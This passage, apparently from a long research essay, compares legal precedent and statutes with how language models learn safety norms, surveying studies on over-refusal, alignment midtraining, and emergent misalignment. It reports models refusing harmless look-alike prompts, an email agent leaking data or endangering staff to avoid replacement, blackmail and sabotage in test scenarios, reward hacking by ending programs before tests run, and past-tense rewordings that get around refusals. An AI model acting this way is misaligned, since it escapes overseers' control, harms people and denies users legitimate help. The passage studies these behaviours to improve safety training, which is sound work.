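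The prediction that plaintiffs win half the time has not held up as a general rule. Theodore Eisenberg found in 1990 that it did not fit American federal civil cases as a whole. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any rate of plaintiff victory is possible if one side knows something the other doesn't. The broader point about selection has held up better, although Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in 2014 that the selection is only partial in the standard models. Plaintiffs should still win more often under a law that favours them, so litigated cases carry information about where the legal standard lies.

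A learner that ignores this kind of selection can badly misread the cases. Suppose requests differ only in how hostile the asker is, from 0 to 10, and annotators refused at 5.2, 5.5 and 6 but answered at 4.5 and 4.8. A learner applying the size principle to the refusals would favor a rule against answering only between 5.2 and 6. Someone who knew that the annotators saw only doubtful requests would instead infer a threshold of about 5, and would assume that there was no example at 9 because nobody doubted it should be refused.

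Safety data sets often have the opposite defect. If every refusal is at 9 or above and every answer at 1 or below, the threshold could be almost anywhere in between.

### Over-refusal and look-alikes

A model over-refuses when it sets the threshold for refusal too low or learns the wrong features. *XSTest*, published by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues in 2023, was an early test for this. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its original standing instructions. The training loss doesn't penalize a rule like "refuse if the prompt mentions killing" unless the data include harmless prompts about killing.

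The problem has since become much smaller in leading commercial models, at least for everyday requests. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused fewer than 1% of the harmless requests in its tests. Harmless requests that seem harmful are harder for models to handle. *OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), contains 80,000 of them. Across more than two dozen models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Many of these models seem to have become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds, without getting much better at telling them apart. Over-refusal also persists in some research models, such as one that Beigi and colleagues repaired in 2026.

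Bianchi and colleagues found that including a small share of refusals in a model's training data made it much safer, but that including too many led it to refuse harmless prompts that looked like harmful ones.

Answered look-alikes correct this, and we can count how many rules they eliminate. Suppose a refused request has five features: the word "inject", a mention of a database, a technical tone, the form of a command, and an intention to steal data. A rule can require any combination of one or more of these features for refusal, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible rules. The table shows how many still fit the data when it also contains one answered request.

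| Answered request | Rules that survive |
|---|---|
| Has none of the five features | 31 |
| Has only the technical tone | 30 |
| Has everything except the intention to steal data | 16 |

The look-alike leaves 16 rules, all of which include the intention to steal data. Generic requests that each have at most one of the harmless features can eliminate only four rules in total, no matter how many such requests the developer adds. This helps explain why, in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a few harmless requests built around trigger words did better than a far larger generic set.

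But 15 of those 16 rules still require something besides the bad intention. One of them is "refuse if the asker intends to steal data *and* uses the word *inject*". A model that learned this rule would help with the same theft if the request didn't use that word. To eliminate these 15 rules, the developer needs a refusal of a request that has the intention and none of the other four features. The harmful examples should therefore vary as much as possible, and the harmless ones should resemble them as closely as possible.

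Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a case of a rule that was too narrow in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). They reworded harmful requests to ask how people used to make something instead of how to make it. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, but to 88% when they tried up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on data that included past-tense refusals largely removed the weakness.

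A model's rule can be too broad and too narrow at once, so that it refuses to explain how to kill a Python process but answers a dangerous question about the past. A rule based on certain words wrongly covers harmless requests that use them and misses harmful requests that don't, so it is a little misleading to treat breadth as a single setting that a developer can raise or lower.

Safety classifiers, which check other models' replies, can learn a similar shortcut and treat refusal wording as a sign that a reply is harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports this shortcut in classifiers whose training data held almost no harmful replies with refusal wording.

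### From one category of harm to another

Look-alikes help with harms that the developer already knows about. For an unseen harm, we want to know whether refusals in some categories lead a model to refuse in another. Most accuracy figures don't measure this, because they come from the categories used in training. Patel and colleagues tested other categories in their toxicity experiments and found uneven transfer.

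Models' internal representations give some indirect evidence. If a model represents harm in general, training it to refuse some harms could also lead it to refuse others through that shared representation. There is less reason to expect this if it represents each category of harm separately. Earlier researchers had found signs of both kinds of representation. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separated the general part from the category-specific part and tested the effect of the category-specific part alone.

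They worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and 11 categories of harm. For each category they wrote 100 pairs of closely matched prompts. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis or, in the harmless version, heirloom tomatoes. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones gives a vector v for the category. A mixed set of pairs from all the categories gives a vector for harm in general. If g is that general vector scaled to length 1, the category's remainder is

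r = v − (v · g) g

which takes out everything in v that points in the general direction.

Park and colleagues then added each remainder to the model's activations while it processed harmless instructions, and asked it whether each one could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers to yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The categories ranked almost the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So in some categories the model's representation of harm is partly specific to the category, while in others the remainder seems to mostly encode the topic.

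The remainders also made models refuse harmless instructions, but for refusals the order of the categories varied more between models (correlations of 0.59 to 0.80). In Alibaba's model, the remainder for hate and harassment raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by only 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A model can therefore judge a request harmful without refusing it, so refusal may not transfer to a new harm even if the model judges it harmful.

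The two parts are also connected. When Park and colleagues added a remainder at one layer, the activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm vector, and did so more than when they added a random vector. A category-specific signal may therefore strengthen the general one. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because an unfamiliar harm that resembles a known category in some specific way could still trigger the general response.

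The results come from three fairly small models and one list of categories, and the study identified refusals by searching for fixed phrases such as "I cannot". More importantly, all three models had already been through safety training, and they refused the harmful prompts in the study. The experiment therefore shows how models represent harms they already refuse, but it doesn't test what happens with harms their refusals don't cover.

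Whether a harm counts as new also depends on who defines the categories. The list of categories puts doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and tracking people's locations together under privacy violations. A request for a timeline of someone's movements ({T,L}) therefore belongs to the same category as a request for a home address, and a developer who held out whole categories would never test transfer from one to the other. Under a finer list, the timeline would count as a new harm.

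It is also hard to test a language model on a harm it has never encountered. A researcher can remove every refusal about tracking people from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data will still contain news reports about stalkers and advice on how to avoid them. If the model then refuses to compile the timeline, it may have learned a broad norm from the refusals about home addresses, or it may have learned only to refuse whatever it already associated with harm.

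## Do stated reasons change what a language model learns from examples?

When a court gives reasons for a decision, later courts have fewer possible rules to infer from it. In the running example, the annotator's reason for refusing a hostile asker determines whether the assistant must also refuse {P,L}, a stranger's request for a listed home address. A language model might use such reasons to narrow down the rule, or it might learn only the outcomes and repeat the reason when asked. Researchers have tested this by putting reasons in documents the model sees before fine-tuning, in the replies it learns to give, and in the requests it answers.

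### Explaining the examples in advance

Li and colleagues' method, model spec midtraining, adds a stage between a model's general training on text and its fine-tuning on examples of the conduct they want. In this stage, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss a model specification and the reasons behind it.

In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B extended the same cheese preferences to either affordable things or American ones, depending on the documents. Because documents full of praise for American things might make a model pro-American by themselves, Li and colleagues also tested the documents without the cheese examples. The documents had a weaker effect alone than in combination with the examples.

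Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this point more closely. Let T be the strength of a model's preference for, say, American things. They calculated

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose these four scores are 0.80, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.40. The documents then raise the score by 0.20 without the cheese examples and by 0.35 with them, so the result is 0.15. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the original method, and they obtained these results on six models:

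| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve values have 95% confidence intervals above zero, one of them barely. For Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, the pro-American result replicated but the affordability result did not. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs, so some of this variation may be chance. Still, the original experiment makes the effect look more reliable than it is. An explanation can determine how a model extends ambiguous examples, but it made no clear difference in about half of these tests.

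### An agent about to lose its job

The same method did much better on a test of harmful conduct, in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges with no emails or tools, so the test was very different from anything they covered.

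Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation for this experiment. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
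|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on replies with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about a written policy before it replies.

This result has held up well. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues released and measured 3% and 11% for the last row. They measured 6% and 11% for versions they trained themselves.

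The documents also greatly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. But with enough examples containing reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Both versions came close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. On this test, the documents behaved much like a prior, which matters most when there is little evidence.

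To find out whether the reasons themselves helped, Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both longer versions led to less harmful conduct than the bare rules, so part of the benefit comes from detail of any kind. The explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The rate of this fault was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations for Qwen2.5-32B, and 6%, 2% and 0% for Qwen3-32B. Reasons may help most here because a rule's wording often leaves room for a convenient reading, which is harder to defend when the rule's purpose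 is known.

### Reasons in the replies

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time.

They first generated a large set of scenarios very similar to the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 replies in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate only fell to 15%.

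Next they generated new replies with extra instructions in place. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit its uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. They then trained the model on only the scenarios and replies, without these instructions. The assistant in these replies again never did what the scenarios tempted it to do, but it discussed its ethics and values much more. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3%.

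| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct conduct with reasoning about values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval more often. The assistant leaves the choice to the people who run the grid, explains why, and suggests ways to speed up approval. These examples look much less like the test than the others do, but they worked as well as a set 28 times the size.

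The advice set also gave the best results on a broader assessment of misconduct, which matters because a model trained on near-copies of a test can pass it after learning only a narrow norm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the synthetic scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

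The most important step in producing the advice was Claude's revision of its own drafts. Claude reviewed each draft reply alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's model specification, and rewrote the reply to fit better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no new training. Without a similar step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error.

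Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone. I think their results support this, but they don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. In one of the replies generated with the extra instructions, the assistant also plans to document the problem, state openly that the decision criteria are flawed, and raise the matter through proper channels. A filter that only checks whether the assistant gave in to the scenario's temptation would miss these differences in what it does. Rewriting advice can also improve the advice itself as well as the explanation. A cleaner experiment would keep the recommended action fixed, word for word, and change only the reason given for it.

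### What else could explain the improvement?

Text about ethics might help by making ethics more prominent, whatever reasons it contains. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives this idea some support. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. Both copies then went through the same reasoning training.

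The two copies scored about the same on most of the chat tests, and both did at least as well as a copy that had seen neither set. On tests with tools, all three copies had similar average scores. If stories about badly behaved AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the reasons in the stories can't explain the improvement.

More attention to values in general can't fully explain the other experiments, because it wouldn't push one copy of a model towards cheap things and another towards American ones. It also wouldn't account for why explanations prevented more misreadings of the rules than subrules of the same length did. OpenAI also used fictional scenarios rather than discussions of a specification, and left out safety training, so its result doesn't show whether explaining a specification would work.

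Better or more varied examples are a more serious alternative explanation. Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training worked better when they added descriptions of tools to the training environments and varied the standing instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them, so this gain didn't come from any explanation of right conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, which improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. Differences in the number of examples are a less likely explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of their comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set.

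Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on chats that showed the desired traits, and the model's scores improved on all four safety tests. Adding documents about the traits improved scores on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts.

A model can easily learn a behavior without learning the reason for it. One team wanted a model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they trained it on unclear questions followed by requests for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the set included no clear questions with direct answers. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

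The models may also have learned to recognize tests, a possibility OpenAI says it didn't control for. Kutasov and colleagues ruled out that their models had seen the blackmail scenarios during general training, because Anthropic published those scenarios after that training had finished. But a model could still recognize that an unfamiliar scenario looks staged, and training on thousands of invented dilemmas could even make it better at this.

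### Insecure code for a class

Other research examines the effects of training examples that show bad conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with insecure code, where the user hadn't asked for the flaws and the assistant never mentioned them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

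How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control led to broad misconduct in the usual tests. The researchers suggested that the second control was harmless because one can explain the assistant's conduct without assuming bad intentions.

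The teacher's request is a fact of the case, so I don't think this result is like a *ratio decidendi*, where how far a ruling reaches depends on the ground for it. The request makes writing a flawed program a way of helping the teacher, whereas slipping a security flaw into someone's program is sabotage. A court could tell these two cases apart from their facts, even if neither judgment gave any reasons. The control therefore shows that a model's generalization depends on the circumstances of an example, but leaves open whether a different reason for the *same* decision would have a similar effect.

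Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, came closer to testing that. They kept the requests and the insecure code the same, but added a sentence to the system prompt during training only. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed much less broad misconduct once that sentence was removed. A sentence describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the errors did not, so the sentence's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues think that such a sentence makes the bad examples less surprising, so learning from them requires less change to the model's general behaviour. The models still wrote insecure code afterwards.

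In later tests, these remedies partly confined the misconduct to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the class version of the insecure code. The models gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary test questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the researchers framed the same questions as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either framing. The effect was far weaker in GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time under the class framing.

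Another experiment trained models on examples that paired the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" with answers matching details of Hitler's life. Without the instruction, the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler. With it, they nearly always did. They also did so at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the results varied a lot between training runs. Training seems to have connected the behaviour partly to the words of the instruction and only partly to its meaning.

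Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first reports might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code. Size can't be the only factor, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model was among the most affected in the original study.

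Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misconduct to training for too long. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the coding behaviour the model was learning. Stopping early is useful advice for developers, but the amount of training can't explain the class control, where two sets with the same code led to different results.

### When examples contradict the explanation

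In law, the reasoning essential to a higher court's decision remains binding even if several lower courts later ignore it. Baines and colleagues tested whether an explanation has any similar authority for a model.

Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described assistants that follow a charter, with rules about skill, past work and whose turn it is. Another described assistants that always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one version of a 110-billion-parameter model on about 190 million tokens of the charter documents, and another on about as many tokens of the cost documents. Each version then learned from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice of crew. When tested on voyages where the principles led to different choices, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter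 90% of the time, and the version trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

This experiment repeats the cheese experiment with a larger model, and here the explanation clearly determined how the model generalized from the examples. But replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that followed the opposite principle lowered these figures to 13% and 46%.

Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects of midtraining are brittle. The result is less surprising if we count only the examples that could distinguish the two principles. All 164 of them pointed the same way, while the other 8,028 fit both principles equally well. If a learner assumes that someone following one principle picks the other principle's crew by mistake 5% of the time, each contrary example favours the other principle by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Five of them favour it by about 2.5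 million to 1, so a learner that treated the documents as a prior should come to favour the other principle.

So the explanation served as evidence about the rule but lacked the authority of a ratio decidendi. This is a practical problem for developers. A developer might explain at length that a listed home address is still private, then include a few examples in which careless annotators answered {P,L}. If no other example tests that combination, the model may well follow the annotators rather than the explanation.

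The documents had a more robust effect in the email agent test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning replies with contrary ones, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. With 20% contrary replies, the model with the documents took harmful actions as often as it had before any of the training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only at 80%.

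The researchers also tested whether explanations carry over to rules that no fine-tuning example required. All the examples could be solved with five of the charter's seven clauses. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two clauses in 53% of test cases if it had seen the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions. Some of the apparent learning from reasons may therefore be learning from examples in the documents.

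### The reason a model gives and the one it acts on

After the change to 2% of its examples, the model with the charter documents mostly chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Baines and colleagues also trained another model with reinforcement learning and let it reason in writing before choosing. That model sometimes quoted the charter accurately and then picked the cheaper crew. The Google DeepMind team saw a milder form of this in its early models, which could name the desired traits but didn't reliably show them.

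Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that the same reason worked in one setting and backfired in another. They studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before any test can run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable in this context prevents the broader misalignment.

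Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses in their systems. The model came to endorse this view, maintained it when challenged, and rated its own hacks less harshly. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

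On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the models with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack. Those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the explanation had increased misalignment. In the models without the documents, the instruction kept the score close to that of models that never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. When their documents connected reward hacking with particular ethical stances that it had not been strongly linked to before, models that learned to hack adopted those stances. The model presumably already associated cheating with bad characters, and the documents may have strengthened that link by discussing the two together so often. Their experiments used only one model, but the explanation fits the other results fairly well. Few texts connect cream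 cheese with a general taste for affordable things, so documents that do so have few existing associations to override.

The comparison with a ratio fails most clearly here. A later court doesn't need to know a judge's real reason for a ruling. If she gave privacy as the ground but was secretly thinking of her own address, the published ground still binds. A model's account of its own norm doesn't bind what it does next, so a developer has to find out which reason the model acts on. Asking the model why it refused the hostile stranger is a poor way to do that. A better way is to give it requests for which the possible reasons lead to different responses, such as {P,L}, which it should refuse if addresses are private even when listed but may answer if only the asker's hostility counted.

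## Do language models learn safety norms better from cases or from written rules?

A developer who wants an assistant to refuse a stranger's request for a listed home address ({P,L}) can write that down as a rule, or show the model how people decided that request and others like it. The two methods resemble statutes and precedents in law. Many developers use both, but researchers disagree about which one developers should rely on more.

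### Principles that need cases

Caputo pairs two alignment methods with two theories of law. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own replies using written principles. This resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should decide hard cases by principle. The second method, which draws on Sunstein's account of analogy, gives the model a set of decided cases.

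Caputo thinks each method needs the other. A model told to be "just" has to infer what that means from its general training text, so its developer can't easily predict what it will do in a new situation. In an experiment Caputo discusses, Anthropic gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model did well and detected harm better than a model trained on human feedback, but more specific principles gave finer control. The weakness of cases, as critics of analogy point out, is that a collection of them doesn't determine which similarities matter.

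Caputo therefore proposes supplementing the written principles with people's decisions about many varied situations. Some of these situations should put two principles in conflict, so that the decisions show which one takes priority. In the running example, decision 3 resolves such a conflict between protecting privacy and helping the courts.

Published model specifications already contain worked examples. OpenAI includes sample requests under the principles in its Model Spec, with replies marked as acceptable or not. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, based on the text, Anthropic's explanations and Anthropic's views about particular cases. Such examples help a model interpret a rule, but they don't seem to bind it independently of the rule, the way the legal reasoning essential to a court's decision binds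 later courts.

### Building a repository of decisions

A group at the University of Washington has worked out how to collect decisions for this purpose. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, started with requests for legal advice and proposed four steps:

1. The researchers collect "seed" questions that someone might put to an AI system. They found 33, many of them on a Reddit forum.
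2. Experts consider five kinds of reply: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer and a follow-up question. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which replies were appropriate and which facts would change their minds.
3. A language model (GPT-4) rewrites the questions, varying one of these facts at a time.
4. Members of the public rate the replies to each version and correct versions that make no sense.

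In one seed question, the owner of a mobile game company that collects and sells user data asks for a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any users were minors. If people accept a specific answer when the users are adults but not when some are children, age must explain the difference, because nothing else has changed. Comparing {P,H,L} with {P,L} would isolate the effect of a hostile asker (H) in the same way.

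Annotators can choose from five kinds of reply, so one who would rather ask what an address is for doesn't have to record a refusal.

Feng and colleagues proposed a process but didn't measure its effect on a model. Two members of the group have since tested whether past cases improve decisions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) asked people and language models to judge online posts using either written guidelines or earlier decisions. The task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment in three Reddit communities, and to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5 for two groups of social media users.

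For each new post, a program retrieved the 15 past posts with the most similar text. The person or model marked each one as a precedent or as inapplicable, and the past decisions on the precedents determined the outcome. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate this method was than written guidelines.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
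| Users who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Accuracy here means agreement with the group's recorded decisions. The precedents came from the same records, which gave them an advantage over guidelines that may have left out much of what the group cared about. The results are good evidence that cases can convey a group's standards better than its published rules do, but we can't judge from them whether those standards are good.

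The people who had reviewed precedents also made a final decision that didn't have to follow the precedents they had picked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The exception was AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points. So showing a decision-maker similar cases may not be enough. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions with language models, because the precedents wouldn't all fit into one prompt.

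### Reasoning from a written policy

One advantage of written rules is that people can read, criticize and change them before a model acts on them. A single rule can also cover combinations that nobody has decided. For example, "Home addresses are private even when listed" settles {P,L}. The experiments with an email agent suggested that rules may work better if the developer explains them.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has four steps:

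1. A model receives a request together with the part of the policy that covers it. It reasons in writing about which rules apply, then replies.
2. A second model scores the reasoning and the reply, and the developer discards the examples with low scores.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the reply. The model therefore has to learn to recall the policy for itself.
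4. Reinforcement learning then rewards new replies that follow the policy.

A training example for {P,L} might contain reasoning that the policy protects private information even if it is available online and that a home address is private, followed by a refusal. But this works only if the model that writes the reasoning and the model that scores it both interpret the policy as the developer intended.

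### Five readers of the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a model can misread a simple rule. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. In the scenario, a couple who seemed unaware of a deadly outbreak and a lockdown asked for the lobby. The model locked them in for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because longer confinement might do more harm than good.

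The researchers, from Peter Henderson's group at Princeton, then measured how often models disagree about rules. They turned principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and asked five open models whether the replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the figure was more than 85%.

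One dissenting model is enough to break unanimity, so He and colleagues also used a finer measure, entropy. If a share p of the readers think that a reply complies, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five readers, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

To limit such disagreement, courts use canons of interpretation, which are standard guides to reading a text, and legislatures and agencies can clarify troublesome wording. He and colleagues tried a version of each. They first instructed the models in how to read a rule, testing 12 strategies such as keeping closely to its words or following its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, entropy was at or near its highest without such instructions. But no strategy was reliable for every rule, and only a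 few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

They then had a model rewrite five rules until a single judge model reached the same verdict under all 12 strategies. A rule to "respect" everyone's privacy and several other rights became a rule not to "infringe upon" them, and its average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. The other four rules' entropy fell to about 0.05 or less.

Some of this improvement may come from rules that demand less. A reply about cooking plainly doesn't infringe anyone's privacy, but readers could disagree about whether it respects privacy. Another rule changed from requiring replies to discourage and oppose torture to requiring that they not promote or condone it, which a reply can satisfy by not mentioning torture. However, most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

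He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between readers doesn't guarantee agreement with the rule's author. For instance, every reader might conclude that giving out a listed address doesn't infringe privacy, even though the developer meant to prohibit it. A decided case could correct that reading. He and colleagues include precedent among the legal devices that reduce ambiguity, but they didn't test it.

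### A direct comparison

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared cases with detailed rules. They used two models with 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3-8B, a chat model from Meta, and Deepthought-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The training data consisted of 500 examples, all of them harmful requests that the model should refuse, from 12 categories of hazard. There were four conditions:

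- **No safety training:** the researchers tested the released model as it was.
- **Bare refusals:** they paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal.
- **Detailed rules:** following deliberative alignment, the model wrote its reasoning and reply with a detailed policy for that hazard in the prompt. GPT-4o then selected the good examples.
- **Brief rules with cases:** the model wrote its reasoning and reply with a short policy and some relevant cases in the prompt.

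In the last two conditions, the prompt included the rules and cases only while the model wrote the training examples. During training and testing, it contained just the request.

The researchers tested the models on 313 harmful requests, both as written and after two automated methods had reworded them to make a model more likely to comply. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered.

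| Model and training | Direct requests | First rewording method | Second rewording method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA: no safety training | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| LLaMA: bare refusals | 0.0 | 37.1 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA: detailed rules | 1.8 | 38.0 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA: brief rules with cases | 0.3 | 30.5 | 12.2 |
| Deepthought: no safety training | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Deepthought: bare refusals | 0.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
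| Deepthought: detailed rules | 2.9 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Deepthought: brief rules with cases | 0.3 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Cases did better than detailed rules in all six comparisons, but by varying amounts. For Deepthought, the advantage was almost 9 percentage points with the second rewording method but only about 1 point with the first. A 1-point difference could easily be chance in a test of 313 requests.

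Bare refusals, which include no reasoning, were best at preventing harmful answers in five of the six comparisons. The argument for cases depends on helpfulness. Jin and colleagues report that bare refusals made the models much less helpful on harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones. Training with cases reduced helpfulness less than training with detailed rules or bare refusals did. It lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 88.0% to 85.2% for LLaMA and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought.

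The researchers also put the rules or cases in the prompt of an untrained model. The next table shows the percentage of reworded requests that each model answered, with the first rewording method before the slash and the second after it. It includes a larger, 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Model | Nothing added | Detailed rules | Brief rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
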